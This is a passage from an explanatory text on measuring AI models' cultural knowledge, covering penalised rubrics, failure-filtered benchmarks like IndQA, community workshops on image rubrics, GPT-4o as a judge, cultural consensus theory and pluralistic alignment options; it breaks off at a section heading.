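Some rubrics also deduct points for errors. *Benchmarking Frontier LLMs on Arabic Cultural and Sociolinguistic Knowledge* (Abdoli, Al-Sumaidaee and colleagues, 2026) used such penalties in a test of Egyptian and Iraqi Arabic for Perle AI, a company that supplies expert-made data. One question asked for the Iraqi nicknames of the 25,000- and 10,000-dinar banknotes, which come from the notes' colours, red and green. The rubric offered 10 points for each nickname, 8 for explaining the colours, 5 for keeping to the two notes and 4 for natural Iraqi dialect. Meta's model Muse Spark earned none of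 these 37 points. The expert deducted 26 points for six errors, such as giving a term for 250 dinars as the name of the 25,000 note and attributing the nicknames to inflation after 2003. The final score was −70 per cent (−26/37).

This system penalizes an invented nickname more heavily than a missing one. That is reasonable for a chatbot, because a user who gets no answer can ask somebody else, while a user who gets a confident wrong answer may repeat it in a shop. However, it seems to conflict with the team's rule that two criteria should never penalize the same error.

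Penalties also make scores depend heavily on the marker. The experts wrote the rewarded criteria before seeing any scored answer, but they added penalties afterwards for the errors they noticed in each answer, and a stricter expert notices more errors. All three models scored far higher on Egyptian questions than on Iraqi ones. Gemini 3.1 Pro, for instance, averaged 67 per cent on Egyptian culture and 17 per cent on Iraqi. But the Egyptian experts were more lenient, and only one expert marked each answer, so Abdoli and colleagues did not conclude that the models know more about Egypt.

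Careful wording removes some of this variation. Abdoli and colleagues told their experts to put one point in each criterion and to include the fact itself, for example "Mentions that the capital of Canada is Ottawa" instead of "Mentions the capital of Canada". A marker can use the second version only if they already know the answer. *Beyond Fluency* (2026), a Saudi test with 31 questions by local experts, also marks answers against separate pass-or-fail criteria, because these show where a model went wrong, while a single overall mark or a preference comparison doesn't.

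### Questions chosen because a model failed them

Experts often try to write questions that current models can't answer, which exposes gaps and keeps a test useful for longer. OpenAI tried every IndQA question on its strongest models at the time (GPT-4o, o3, GPT-4.5 and, for part of the set, GPT-5) and kept only those that most of the models failed. Because this filter removed the questions that the models handled well, a model can score low on IndQA and still answer most questions about India correctly.

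This kind of filter also distorts comparisons between companies. Suppose company A's model and company B's model each answer 600 of 1,000 questions correctly, and a developer keeps only the 400 that A's model failed. A's model scores zero on those questions. If the two models make unrelated mistakes, B's model still answers 60 per cent of them correctly, so two equally good models appear to be 60 points apart. The distortion is smaller in practice because real models share much of their training text and therefore many of their mistakes. But A's next model will probably have some of the same weaknesses as the old one, so the disadvantage can persist.

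OpenAI's filter kept questions that GPT-5's predecessors, and in part GPT-5 itself, had failed, and OpenAI acknowledges that this could disadvantage all its models. According to Adda247, an Indian exam-preparation site, GPT-5 scored 34.9 per cent at launch and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro 34.3 per cent. Because of the filter, this near-tie can't show which model knew more about India.

OpenAI recommends using IndQA to follow progress within one family of models instead, but the filter affects that comparison too. A model's answers vary from one attempt to the next, so GPT-4o failed some questions that it would usually get right. A later model can gain points on those questions without having more cultural knowledge. Testing models on a random sample of unfiltered questions as well as the difficult ones would show how much of the apparent progress was real.

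Lin and colleagues filtered their questions with three models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Alibaba. A question counted as difficult if at most one of the three answered it correctly. The volunteers then tried to make the easier questions harder, for example by replacing "Hong Kong" with the MacLehose Trail, a hiking route there. The filter included no Google model, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored highest, at 44.5 per cent. However, it had web search, which GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4 did not. Without search, Gemini, GPT-5 and Claude all scored between 36.7 and 37.9 per cent, so Gemini gained no obvious advantage from Google's absence from the filter.

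Difficult questions can also be less useful. Questions about an obscure trail are harder than questions about the city, but far fewer people need the answers. Experts who are trying to write questions that a model will get wrong will tend towards rare facts, whereas a resident might care more about whether the model gets ordinary manners right.

### Discussing examples in workshops

People often find it easier to say what is wrong with an example than to describe a good one from scratch. *Evaluating AI-Generated Images of Cultural Artifacts with Community-Informed Rubrics* (Johnson, Sudharsan and colleagues, 2026) uses this tendency. Microsoft Research led the study, which was presented at FAccT, a conference on fairness and accountability in computing. The study concerns images rather than text, although a language model that accepts images later did some of the marking.

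The 27 participants came from three communities, and each community discussed two artefacts:

- Ten blind or low-vision people in Britain discussed the guide cane and the braille notetaker, an electronic device for writing and reading notes in braille.
- Nine people from Tamil Nadu discussed the *pallanguzhi*, a board game played with shells or seeds, and the *mridangam*, a drum.
- Eight people from Kerala discussed the *Kasavu* saree and the *chundan vallam*, a long racing boat.

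The researchers showed participants AI-generated images, and in Britain some real photographs, and asked whether each image was fit to show to the public and why. The facilitator read out a description for the blind and low-vision participants, and each of them brought a partner, usually sighted, who could add detail. The Indian participants met in groups of four or five and rated 16 images of one artefact. The researchers then asked what a good image has to show.

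When people react to examples, they mention requirements they might otherwise never think to state. Few cane users would think to say that a guide cane shouldn't have candy-cane stripes until they had seen one that did. Participants also explained why details matter, such as the leather straps along the mridangam, which players use to tune the drum. One person said of the Kasavu saree, "if it's not white with a gold border, then it's just a saree". The method's weakness is that people mostly discuss the mistakes they are shown, and another image generator may make different ones.

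The researchers used these discussions to write 48 yes-or-no criteria, with five to ten for each artefact. An image counts as appropriate only if it meets every criterion for its artefact.

Participants disagreed about 33 per cent of the workshop images, ranging from 13 per cent for the boat to 63 per cent for the board game. The researchers left out criteria that participants strongly contested, such as whether a guide cane may have red reflective tape. They had learned in the workshops that a red band often signals that the user is deafblind. The final rubric omits this detail, which matters to a small group within the community. Johnson and colleagues acknowledge that dropping contested points can reproduce dominant views.

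Some shared preferences also disappeared from the rubric. Blind participants consistently preferred notetakers with a braille keyboard, partly because they wanted to encourage public investment in accessible technology. Devices with an ordinary keyboard also exist, and the rubric accepts both, so it does not record this preference.

To check the rubrics, the researchers applied them to the workshop images and compared the results with the participants' majority opinion. The two matched for more than 80 per cent of images. This is weaker evidence than it appears, because the rubrics came from the same images. For the mridangam, all 16 images failed the rubric, while the participants accepted two. The match was therefore 88 per cent, the same as if someone had rejected every image without looking.

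### What GPT-4o wrote instead

Johnson and colleagues also asked GPT-4o to write a rubric for each artefact. The rubric for the braille notetaker required "a screen or output display for visual feedback", which is of no use to a blind person. The guide cane rubric required a red band, a feature the participants disagreed about. The mridangam rubric didn't mention the black disc in the middle of each drumhead, which gives the drum its tone.

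GPT-4o's saree rubric was much better and differed from the community's mainly in allowing silk as well as cotton. Only four people discussed the saree, so the insistence on cotton may not be general in Kerala. The researchers compared the rubrics themselves, using one GPT-4o rubric per artefact. A newer model would probably make fewer factual mistakes, but it still couldn't decide for blind people which kind of keyboard they would like the public to see.

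Johnson and colleagues suggest that developers who can't hold thousands of workshops first ask a few community members to check a model-written rubric, then organise a workshop only if those members find serious problems. This check would have caught the notetaker's display at once. It would be less reliable at finding missing criteria, because people reading a plausible list may not notice what it lacks.

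### A language model as the marker

The researchers then tested whether GPT-4o could apply the community rubrics. They generated 50 new images of each artefact with five image generators. For each artefact, the researcher who had run its workshops marked the images by hand, and GPT-4o marked them separately. Their marks agreed on 78 to 88 per cent of images, depending on the artefact.

These figures need a comparison with the base rate, the share of images that the human marked as appropriate. For the notetaker images, that share was only 8 per cent, so a marker who always answered "inappropriate" would agree with the human 92 per cent of the time, compared with 82 per cent for GPT-4o. The table repeats the calculation for all six artefacts.

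| Artefact | Appropriate, by human marking | Agreement from always answering "inappropriate" | GPT-4o's agreement, all images | GPT-4o's agreement, appropriate images | GPT-4o's agreement, inappropriate images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guide cane | 40% | 60% | 84% | 84% | 83% |
| Braille notetaker | 8% | 92% | 82% | 65% | 83% |
| Pallanguzhi | 18% | 82% | 78% | 22% | 90% |
| Mridangam | 10% | 90% | 84% | 76% | 85% |
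| Kasavu saree | 12% | 88% | 88% | 87% | 88% |
| Chundan vallam | 0% | 100% | 83% | None to mark | 83% |

GPT-4o beat the constant answer only on the guide cane. It tied on the saree and did worse on the other four artefacts.

GPT-4o could still be useful, because a marker who rejects everything never finds a good image. A fairer measure is the average of the last two columns, on which rejecting every image always scores 50 per cent. GPT-4o scores about 84 per cent for the cane, 88 for the saree, 81 for the mridangam and 74 for the notetaker, but only 56 for the pallanguzhi, which is close to guessing. These figures are rough, since only four of the 50 notetaker images were appropriate.

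The consequences depend on how a developer uses the marks. GPT-4o passed 20 per cent of the notetaker images, but only about 5 per cent of the total (65 per cent of 8 per cent) were passed by both it and the human, so the human had rejected roughly three quarters of the images it passed. A company that published every image GPT-4o approved would mostly publish bad ones. GPT-4o would do much better at discarding the worst images before people look at the rest, except for the pallanguzhi, where it would also discard most of the good ones.

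Many of the errors involved shapes and materials. The human marker found correctly arranged braille in 10 per cent of the notetaker images, while GPT-4o found it in 66 per cent. The two agreed 98 per cent of the time on whether a cane had white sections, but every cane did, so always answering "yes" would have produced 100 per cent agreement.

Newer models have a similar weakness with text. Abdoli and colleagues compared five model judges with their Arabic experts. GPT-5.4, the closest, differed from the experts' scores by an average of 12.2 percentage points on cultural questions and 8.2 points on linguistic ones. All five judges were less accurate on cultural questions than on linguistic ones. The team attributes this to criteria that depend on a native speaker's judgement, such as whether a phrase sounds natural.

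Human markers also need more than the written criteria. In the image study, a second researcher who hadn't dealt with the participants applied the same rubrics. The two researchers agreed on only 64 per cent of the guide cane images, compared with 88 to 100 per cent for each of the other artefacts. One had read "sections that are a white color" to mean at least two sections, a problem that better wording would fix.

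The two researchers interpreted the rubric's rule against "heavy embellishments" on the saree differently. The workshop participants had accepted patterns within the gold border and objected to decoration on the rest of the cloth. The first researcher remembered this distinction, which the rubric left out, while the second assumed that the rule banned all embellishment. Example images of acceptable and unacceptable sarees would have helped both human and model markers.

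### Artists who bring their own material

Examples can also replace criteria altogether. *Beyond Bias* (Prasad, Singh and Simmons, 2026) describes nine workshops that the company Gooey.AI organised with Goethe-Institut India for more than 200 participants. Artists and other cultural practitioners assembled collections of images and used them to fine-tune an image generator with LoRA, a method that trains a small set of additional weights and leaves the original model unchanged. They then compared the results with those of commercial systems.

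One participant worked from her own embroidery. An embroiderer can show which textures and patterns belong to her tradition without naming them, which is useful because much of a craft may be hard to put into words. Others worked with Mughal miniatures, the small, densely detailed paintings of the Mughal courts. Ordinary generators produced symmetrical palaces and decorative clothing when given the term. The participants' versions included women protesting in New Delhi and riding bicycles, so they treated the miniature as a living form and not just a historical style.

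Participants repeatedly observed that an image could have the right style and still miss the social, political or historical meaning of a practice. Training on examples doesn't obviously solve this, because the images contain no explanation of why an artist placed a figure where she did. Other people also can't easily check what the model has learned. Prasad and colleagues rely on participants' reflections and report no blind comparison of the images. The workshops therefore show that artists can adapt a model to their own material, but not how much better the results are.

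### What is hard to write as a criterion

People recognise the right tone more easily than they define it. *MENLO* (2025), a project on native-like quality in 47 languages, marks formality, politeness and humour on five-point scales instead of with yes-or-no criteria. Top marks for formality require "a tone that is perfectly suited to the context". A scale can show that one answer is somewhat better than another, but this description only helps a marker who already knows what suits the context. Human markers need the same knowledge in *Do Language Models Understand Igbo Culture?* (2026), where they score four qualities, including contextual appropriateness, from 0 to 2.

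Many social rules also depend on details that no general criterion can list. A criterion that rewards refusing an offer at first, as taarof often requires, would penalise good manners in situations where refusing is out of place. Rubrics for norms therefore have to be written for particular situations, which takes a lot of work, and a model may still fail in a situation that nobody thought to describe.

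Stories and oral traditions pose a different problem, because two versions can both be right. *Whose Facts Count?* (2026) proposes a way to audit tests for this problem. An auditor scores each question from 0 to 2 on six possible faults, including demanding exactly one answer and requiring an answer that only written archives could supply. If two villages tell the same legend with different endings and the criterion is based on the printed version, a model that gives the other village's ending would be marked wrong, even if every child there knows it. Experts can list both endings as acceptable, but the list will never include the version a storyteller adapts to a particular audience. A recording with the storyteller's own explanation would preserve more of that version than a rubric, and someone who knows the tradition would have to mark the answers.

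## Combining the answers of experts from one community

Experts from the same community often give different answers to the same question. One may have guessed, another may have misread the question, and a third may have grown up with a different version of the custom. The developer usually can't tell which has happened, because nobody has a list of correct answers to check against.

The simplest way to combine the answers is a majority vote. It works well if people answer independently and each is right more often than wrong. When five people each have a 70 per cent chance of being right on a yes-or-no question, their majority is right 84 per cent of the time. Madhusudan and colleagues used a stricter rule, requiring four out of five participants to agree.

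A majority vote gives everyone the same weight, however much they know. Suppose a developer asks three people about temple etiquette. One has a 95 per cent chance of being right, and the other two, who mostly guess, each have a 55 per cent chance. The majority answer is right only 77 per cent of the time, so the developer would do better to rely on the first person alone. But it is difficult to identify that person without already knowing the answers.

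### Cultural consensus theory

In *Culture as Consensus*, Romney, Weller and Batchelder (1986) developed cultural consensus theory, a method for estimating from people's answers themselves how much each person knows and, at the same time, which answers are correct. It assumes that knowledge makes people agree. Tennis players asked about the rules of tennis will mostly give the same answers, while people who have never played will guess, and their guesses will differ.

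Fieldwork offered some support for this idea. The anthropologist Boster had walked through gardens with Aguaruna people in the Peruvian Amazon and asked them to name each manioc plant. Those who agreed most with others also gave the most consistent answers when he asked again, which would not have happened if they were guessing.

The theory makes three assumptions. First, every question has a single answer that is correct according to the culture, and that answer applies to the whole group. Second, people answer independently, so they give similar answers only because they know the same things. Third, all questions are equally difficult, so a person is as likely to know one answer as any other.

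### Estimating competence from agreement

A person's cultural competence, $D$, is the probability that they know the answer to a question. If they don't know it, they guess among the $L$ options. Their chance of giving the correct answer is therefore

$$D + \frac{1-D}{L}$$

For example, someone with a competence of 0.7 knows 70 per cent of the answers. If each question has five options, they guess a fifth of the remaining 30 per cent correctly, so they answer 76 per cent of the questions correctly.

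A teacher with an answer key could work backwards from a student's score to $D$. Without a key, Romney and colleagues instead look at how often two people, $i$ and $j$, give the same answer. Both may know the answer, one may know it while the other guesses it, or neither may know it and both may happen to guess the same option. Adding up these probabilities gives

$$M_{ij} = D_iD_j + \frac{D_i(1-D_j) + D_j(1-D_i)}{L} + \frac{(1-D_i)(1-D_j)}{L} = D_iD_j + \frac{1-D_iD_j}{L}$$

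and rearranging it gives

$$D_iD_j = \frac{L\,M_{ij} - 1}{L-1}$$

The right-hand side is the pair's agreement corrected for guessing. Two people who guess at every true-false question still agree half the time, and the correction sets that level of agreement to zero.

One pair gives only the product of two competences, but three people form three pairs, which is enough to find all three competences. Suppose Anbu and Bhavani match on 78 per cent of true-false questions, Anbu and Chandran on 70 per cent, and Bhavani and Chandran on 67.5 per cent. After correction, the products are 0.56, 0.40 and 0.35. Multiplying the first two and dividing by the third gives the square of Anbu's competence, 0.64, so Anbu's competence is 0.8. Bhavani's is then 0.7 and Chandran's is 0.5.

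Larger groups have many more pairs than people, and because of chance no set of competences fits every pair exactly. Romney and colleagues find the best-fitting competences with factor analysis, a statistical technique for identifying a few quantities that underlie many correlations.

### Weighting the answers

The next step is to work out the correct answers, giving more weight to people with higher competence. Romney and colleagues illustrate this with two informants (people a researcher interviews about their own culture) and one true-false question. The informants' competences are 0.8 and 0.2, so the first has a 90 per cent chance of being right and the second has a 60 per cent chance. Before either answers, "true" and "false" are equally likely.

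Suppose both say "true". If the correct answer is "true", the probability of this is 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54. If it is "false", both must be wrong, which has a probability of 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.04. Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for updating a probability on new evidence, then gives the probability that "true" is correct:

$$\frac{0.54}{0.54 + 0.04} = 0.931$$

If the weaker informant says "false" instead, the two probabilities become 0.36 and 0.06, and the result is 0.857. A majority vote would be tied, but here the weaker informant's dissent only makes the stronger informant's answer a little less certain.

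For true-false questions, the method amounts to a weighted vote in which each person's weight is

$$\ln\frac{1+D}{1-D}$$

An informant with a competence of 0.8 gets a weight of 2.20 and one with a competence of 0.2 gets 0.41, so the stronger informant outweighs five of the weaker ones. An informant who only guesses gets a weight of zero. The weight rises steeply as competence approaches 1, so overestimating one informant's competence can let that person overrule everyone else.

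### Tests with a known answer key

Romney and colleagues tested the method on 41 students at the University of California, Irvine, who answered 40 true-false questions on general knowledge. They estimated each student's competence using only the pattern of agreement among the students' answers. These estimates had a correlation of 0.93 with the students' real scores, corrected for guessing. In two multiple-choice university examinations, the correlations were 0.98 and 0.89.

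These correlations show that the method can recover a person's score, but a score is partly luck. If all 41 students had a competence of 0.5, they would average 30 correct answers, but most would score between 25 and 35. Their estimated competences would then range from about 0.25 to 0.75, even though they all knew the same amount. By a rough calculation, luck accounts for about half of the variance in the students' real scores. A lucky guesser also agrees more with the other students, so luck affects both estimates and raises the correlation between them.

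*Competence, Agreement, and Luck* (2013) provides a test of whether the differences in competence within a group are larger than chance would produce. A developer should run such a test before calling anyone the best expert. If it finds no real differences, a majority vote is good enough, since a weighted vote with equal weights is a majority vote.

The method also inferred the correct answers to 39 of the 40 questions. The exception was the statement that an actor named Burton played Spartacus. Most students thought this was true, but Kirk Douglas played the role. Weighting the students' answers could not correct a mistake that most of them shared.

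Another question shows more clearly that the method measures shared knowledge. The researchers' answer key marks as false the statement that the Italian city destroyed by Vesuvius in 79 AD was called Herculaneum, and the students' consensus agreed. But the eruption destroyed both Herculaneum and the more famous Pompeii, which was probably the answer the question writers had in mind. The students and the question writers shared the same incomplete knowledge.

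Romney and colleagues then repeated the analysis with just four of the students, two strong and two weak. The method recovered 37 of the 40 answers. It reached at least 99 per cent confidence on 28 questions, and all 28 answers were right. Most of this accuracy doesn't depend on the weighting, because a majority vote would have given the same answers on the 30 questions where the students didn't split two against two. On the ten ties, the weighted vote got seven right, compared with an average of five for tossing a coin.

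Each of the two strong students alone got 36 answers right. The method's advantage is that it identified them without the answer key, though imprecisely. It estimated their competences at about 0.91 and 0.77 even though their scores were identical, so the higher-rated student's vote weighed almost exactly as much as the other three votes combined.

### How many experts a developer needs

Romney and colleagues calculated the smallest number of informants needed for true-false questions. With an average competence of 0.7, nine informants have at least a 95 per cent chance of settling each question correctly at 99 per cent confidence. The number rises to 14 at a competence of 0.6 and to 23 at 0.5.

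Informants with a competence of 0.7 are right 85 per cent of the time, so each vote multiplies the odds in favour of an answer by 5.7 (0.85 divided by 0.15). A lead of two votes gives odds of 32 to 1, and a lead of three gives 182 to 1. An answer therefore needs a lead of at least three votes to reach 99 per cent confidence, which means odds of 99 to 1. Among nine such informants, the correct answer leads by at least three votes about 97 per cent of the time. At a competence of 0.5, each vote only triples the odds, so the correct answer needs a lead of five votes, even though these informants make more mistakes.

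These figures are minimums because they assume that the researcher knows the informants' average competence, which a developer usually has to estimate from the same answers. They also assume that the informants answer independently, an assumption that is easily violated. Workshop participants who discuss a question before answering may all repeat the most confident speaker's answer. Online participants who paste the questions into the same chatbot would agree almost perfectly, and the method would rate them as the most competent in the group.

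Agreement between experts is stronger evidence that they know the answer when they fill in a blank than when they choose true or false, because people who don't know an answer rarely invent the same wrong one. When Romney and colleagues turned their quiz into fill-in-the-blank questions, one of these was as reliable as about five true-false questions. For example, if four out of five experts independently write "Durga Puja", that is better evidence than if four out of five tick "yes".

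### Diseases in Guatemala

Factor analysis can also show that a group has no shared answers. If everyone draws on the same knowledge, one factor, competence, should explain most of the pattern of agreement. Researchers usually require the first factor to be at least three times as large as the second, and nobody's competence to be negative.

Weller had interviewed people in a Guatemalan town about 27 diseases. They sorted the diseases into contagious and non-contagious, and separately into those that need "hot" remedies and those that need "cold" ones. The hot-cold distinction belongs to a traditional theory of medicine, and many writers had assumed that people in Latin America share it in the same way as they share beliefs about contagion. Romney and colleagues analysed both sets of answers.

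| | Contagious or not | Hot or cold remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Informants | 24 | 23 |
| Variation explained by the first factor | 69% | 23% |
| Variation explained by the second factor | 8% | 20% |
| Informants with negative values on the first factor | 0 | 11 |
| Average correlation between two informants | 0.69 | 0.13 |

The 24 informants had an average competence of 0.82 on contagion, and the method classified every disease with more than 99.99 per cent confidence. All the informants agreed that measles was contagious and arthritis was not.

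On remedies, the first two factors were almost equal, so the researchers could not use the method to infer shared answers. To check whether the sample contained two groups with different beliefs, they separately analysed the 12 people with positive values. That group had no dominant factor either (24 against 22 per cent).

A majority vote would not have revealed this disagreement. Twelve of the 23 informants said that cancer did not need a cold remedy and 11 said that it did, so a developer who counted votes would have recorded as a local belief something that only just over half of them held. A developer who relied on the older literature might have made a similar mistake by assuming that people who share a well-known theory of medicine also agree on the remedies.

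### When agreement is a poor guide to knowledge

Sibley, Hruschka and colleagues (2009), in *Cultural Theories of Postpartum Bleeding in Matlab, Bangladesh*, asked 149 people 234 yes-or-no questions about bleeding after childbirth. Ninety-eight were local women without medical training, 37 were traditional birth attendants, and 14 were trained attendants such as doctors, nurses and midwives. The researchers fitted the consensus model to the answers of the 135 people in the first two groups. The first factor was more than five times as large as the second, which indicated that these people shared a set of beliefs. Their average competence was 0.59.

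One of these beliefs was that *alga batas*, or malevolent spirits, can cause life-threatening bleeding. Eighty-four per cent of the local women and 78 per cent of the traditional attendants agreed, but none of the trained attendants did. All the trained attendants named a retained placenta as a cause, compared with 45 per cent of the local women and 30 per cent of the traditional attendants.

If the researchers had put all 149 people in one group, the consensus would still have been that spirits were to blame, and the trained attendants' answers to these questions would have counted as errors. Pothugunta and Lalor (2026) apply the theory to language models in *Carefully Considering Culture* and likewise warn that high competence means closeness to the majority's answers, not better knowledge. The consensus is the right answer when someone asks what people in Matlab believe, but it would be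 dangerous to give it to a woman who is bleeding and asks what to do.

Knowing about the belief can still improve the advice. Sibley and colleagues recommend telling families that excessive bleeding needs immediate skilled care whatever the cause, including *alga batas*. This lets a family seek help without first giving up its explanation. The belief may also matter less in practice than the interviews suggest, because people named spirits as the cause in only one of 18 detailed accounts of real emergencies.

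Another weakness of the theory is that it treats every dissenting answer as an error, so in a large group even a modest lead produces very high confidence. When asked whether a retained placenta could cause life-threatening bleeding, about 55 of the 135 people said yes and about 80 said no. At an average competence of 0.59, that lead of 25 votes makes "no" practically certain under the theory, although two people in five disagree. Sibley and colleagues avoided the problem by counting an answer as shared only if at least 72 per cent of the group gave it. A developer should record the percentage who agree as well as the inferred answer.

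The same problem can affect a ritual specialist. If a priest knows the full version of a rite and everyone else knows only the public version, the priest's answers will look like mistakes. In practice, specialists sometimes score high on competence and sometimes don't. A study in Mexico found that healers agreed with one another about diseases more than other people did. But Aunger (1999), in *Against Idealism/Contra Consensus*, found that recognised keepers of traditional knowledge in the Ituri Forest, in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, were not the ones who scored high. A developer who automatically dropped informants with low scores might therefore drop the person who knows most, so it would be better to ask those informants why their answers differ.

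Habits of answering can also look like knowledge. Suppose two people know nothing about a topic but each say "yes" to 80 per cent of the questions. They will match 68 per cent of the time, which gives a corrected agreement of 0.36 and an estimated competence of 0.6 each. Romney and colleagues suggest a version of the method that measures agreement by covariance, which removes this effect. A questionnaire with equal numbers of "yes" and "no" answers makes it easier to notice people who agree with everything.

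### Aunger's case against consensus

Aunger objects to representing a culture by its consensus. He tested the method on interviews with 450 people from several ethnic groups in the Ituri Forest about which foods they avoid. He repeatedly ran the analysis with changes, such as leaving out the youngest people or coding the answers differently, and the consensus answers changed each time. The answers from random samples of different sizes within a single ethnic group varied almost as much as those from different groups. People's competence also depended on whom he grouped them with.

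He argues further that sharing a belief is neither necessary nor sufficient for it to be cultural. Ideas about hot and cold remedies go back to ancient Greek medicine and spread from person to person, so they are part of a culture, yet people disagree about the details. But when Americans were asked to classify foods as hot or cold in the medical sense, they agreed with one another as much as people who have such a theory, apparently because they thought of spiciness and serving temperature. A developer who saw only these answers could wrongly conclude that Americans share this medical tradition.

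Aunger considers a belief cultural if people learned it from others, and he argues that researchers should describe how beliefs vary within a group instead of looking for one correct version. He also warns that a consensus can hide inequality, since powerful people influence which beliefs become common. For instance, the majority opinion in a village about what a widow may wear could conceal disagreement among the widows.

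Supporters of the theory can reasonably answer parts of this criticism. Romney and colleagues designed it for topics on which people largely agree, and explicitly excluded personal preferences. The theory's failure on hot and cold remedies is also useful, because it stops a researcher from claiming a shared list of answers. Aunger acknowledges that users of the method would consider some of his sampling and recoding irregular. He also cites the anthropologist Roy D'Andrade, who concluded in 1995 that some cultural knowledge is widely shared while other knowledge belongs to particular subgroups, which leaves room for both approaches.

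Aunger's results on sampling are harder to dismiss, because a developer's panel is always a small and somewhat accidental sample. One precaution is to split the experts randomly into two halves, analyse each half and keep only the answers that both produce. The developer would still need to recruit widely, since two halves of an unrepresentative panel can agree.

The dispute over the meaning of "culture" matters less for factual questions. A developer who wants to know which festival brings shop discounts can use the consensus without believing that it is the culture itself. For values and contested customs, Aunger's approach is safer, because a model also needs information about the spread of opinion. Consensus analysis would not have kept the disputed details that Johnson and colleagues left out of their rubrics, since it too favours the majority.

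### Beyond a single answer key

Later researchers relaxed the assumptions of the original theory. Anders, Oravecz and Batchelder (2014) developed a version for answers on a continuous scale in *Cultural consensus theory for continuous responses*. It estimates the shared answers, how difficult each question is, and how each person tends to use the scale. Anders and Batchelder (2015) did the same for ordered categories, such as a five-point rating of politeness, in *Cultural Consensus Theory for the Ordinal Data Case*.

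*Harnessing Collective Intelligence Under a Lack of Cultural Consensus* (2023) describes two ways that people differ in using a rating scale. One person may rate everything a point higher than others do, and another may use only the middle of the scale. Three experts who rate a reply's politeness 3, 4 and 5 may therefore have the same opinion of it. A simple average can't distinguish this from real disagreement, but a method that uses each expert's ratings of many replies can.

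These newer methods still need people to answer many questions. *A statistical model for aggregating judgments by incorporating peer predictions* (2017) presents one that works for a single question, by also asking people to predict how others will answer. A student who knew that Kirk Douglas played Spartacus might also have predicted that most others would say Burton. Such predictions can reveal that a minority knows something the majority doesn't, though they are less useful when neither side knows what the other thinks.

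The most important extension allows a group to have several answer keys. The methods of Anders and colleagues use people's replies to sort them into clusters, each with its own shared answers. *Consensus Analysis for Populations With Latent Subgroups* makes these methods available in a software package called CCTpack. A developer who recruited by country could use it to discover a division by region or faith that they hadn't thought to ask about. But each extra answer key is estimated from fewer people, so a panel of five is too small for this.

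Sorting people into clusters can also be too rigid. In *When there is more than one answer key*, Hruschka, Sibley and colleagues (2008) identified two sets of beliefs in Matlab, one associated with traditional birth attendants and the other with trained ones. They also asked how far each person draws on both, since people learn from their families as well as from school and work. None of the 14 trained attendants thought that spirits cause life-threatening bleeding, but four of them said that people treat spirit-caused bleeding with amulets or blessings. They were probably describing what families around them do, which a developer would want to learn from them.

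## Combining judgements when communities disagree

Cultural consensus theory can show what each group believes, but a developer still has to decide which belief a model should act on. Suppose a user writes, "My mother can't live alone any more. Should she move in with me or go into a care home?" The developer has asked 90 people from community A and 10 from community B this question. In A, 80 people would take her in, but in B only two would. The remaining 18 people across both communities prefer a care home.

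A majority vote gives 82 to 18 for taking her in. When experts estimate a fact, extra votes bring the majority closer to the truth, but here they only reflect how many people the developer recruited from each community. If the developer had recruited 10 people from A and 90 from B, the result would have reversed without anyone changing their mind.

Averaging can produce an answer that suits nobody. Suppose two equally large communities rate the options from 1 (care home) to 5 (move in), and everyone in the first chooses 1 while everyone in the second chooses 5. The average is 3, which might mean that the mother spends half of each week in each place, an arrangement nobody recommended.

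### What reward training does with disagreement

Reinforcement learning from human feedback also pools people's judgements, though less visibly. The reward model usually assumes that the probability that a person prefers one answer to another depends only on the difference between the answers' scores. It therefore treats disagreement as noise around one shared opinion.

Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, explain what happens when the disagreement is real. With unlimited comparisons and a separate score for every answer, training ranks the answers by their Borda score, named after an eighteenth-century French voting theorist:

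$$\text{Borda}(y) = \text{average over } y' \text{ of } P(y \succ y')$$

Here $P(y \succ y')$ is the share of people who prefer $y$ to $y'$, and the average runs over the other candidate answers.

Suppose a more evenly divided panel compares three answers: "take her in", "ask her what she wants" and "find a care home". Fifty-five per cent rank them in that order. The other 45 per cent put asking first, the care home second and taking her in last. Fifty-five per cent prefer "take her in" to each alternative, so it scores 0.55. Only 45 per cent prefer asking to taking her in, but everyone prefers asking to the care home, so asking scores 0.725 and wins, although most of the panel ranked "take her in" first.

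The Borda score favours answers that few people dislike, which can protect a minority but can also favour bland answers. Many developers, however, first reduce each comparison to the majority's verdict. "Take her in" then wins both of its comparisons and ranks first. The same opinions therefore produce a different model because of a step that looks like routine data cleaning.

### Options for the model's answer

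*A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) defines three ways for a model to reflect more than one view. An *Overton pluralistic* model presents all the reasonable answers to a question. The term comes from the Overton window, the range of ideas the public finds acceptable at a given time. A *steerably pluralistic* model can answer faithfully from a chosen perspective, such as a particular culture's. A *distributionally pluralistic* model gives each answer as often as a chosen population would. The table also includes averaging the groups' judgements and keeping only what every group accepts.

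| Option | Reply about the mother | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Average | Half of each week in each place | Nobody recommended it |
| The user's own culture (steerable) | Take her in, for a user from A; find a care home, for a user from B | The user may disagree with their community |
| Several views (Overton) | The reasons for each choice | A weak answer can seem as good as a strong one |
| The spread of views (distributional) | "Take her in" in 82 of 100 conversations, "care home" in 18 | Each user's advice depends on chance |
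| Common ground | Ask her what she wants | The user may still not know what to do |

Questions of fact usually don't need a method for combining judgements. Sorensen and colleagues count an answer as correct if someone can conclusively verify it, or if the overwhelming majority of people across backgrounds agree with it. Whether a retained placenta can cause dangerous bleeding has a correct answer, and presenting two sides would create a false balance. The benefits a mother can claim vary by country, but the question has a correct answer once the country is known.

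Steerable pluralism suits questions of manners because a guest needs to know what their particular hosts expect. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) describes cultural alignment as a popular use of this approach. If the user hasn't said where they are, the model can ask.

For moral questions, Overton pluralism is usually the better default, since the user has to live with the decision and may not share their community's view. But someone who asks what their own faith teaches about caring for parents wants an answer from within that faith. Distributional pluralism suits other tasks, such as predicting how a population will answer a survey.

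An Overton pluralistic model needs a rule for deciding which answers are reasonable. Sorensen and colleagues suggest polling people and setting a minimum level of support. If the developer applied a 20 per cent minimum to all 100 people in the example, the care home would be excluded, although eight out of ten people in B prefer it. Applying the minimum within each community would keep it.

Modular Pluralism combines the output of several community-specific models, while *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) trains one small model to give several perspectives.

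### Group-aware agreement in Polis

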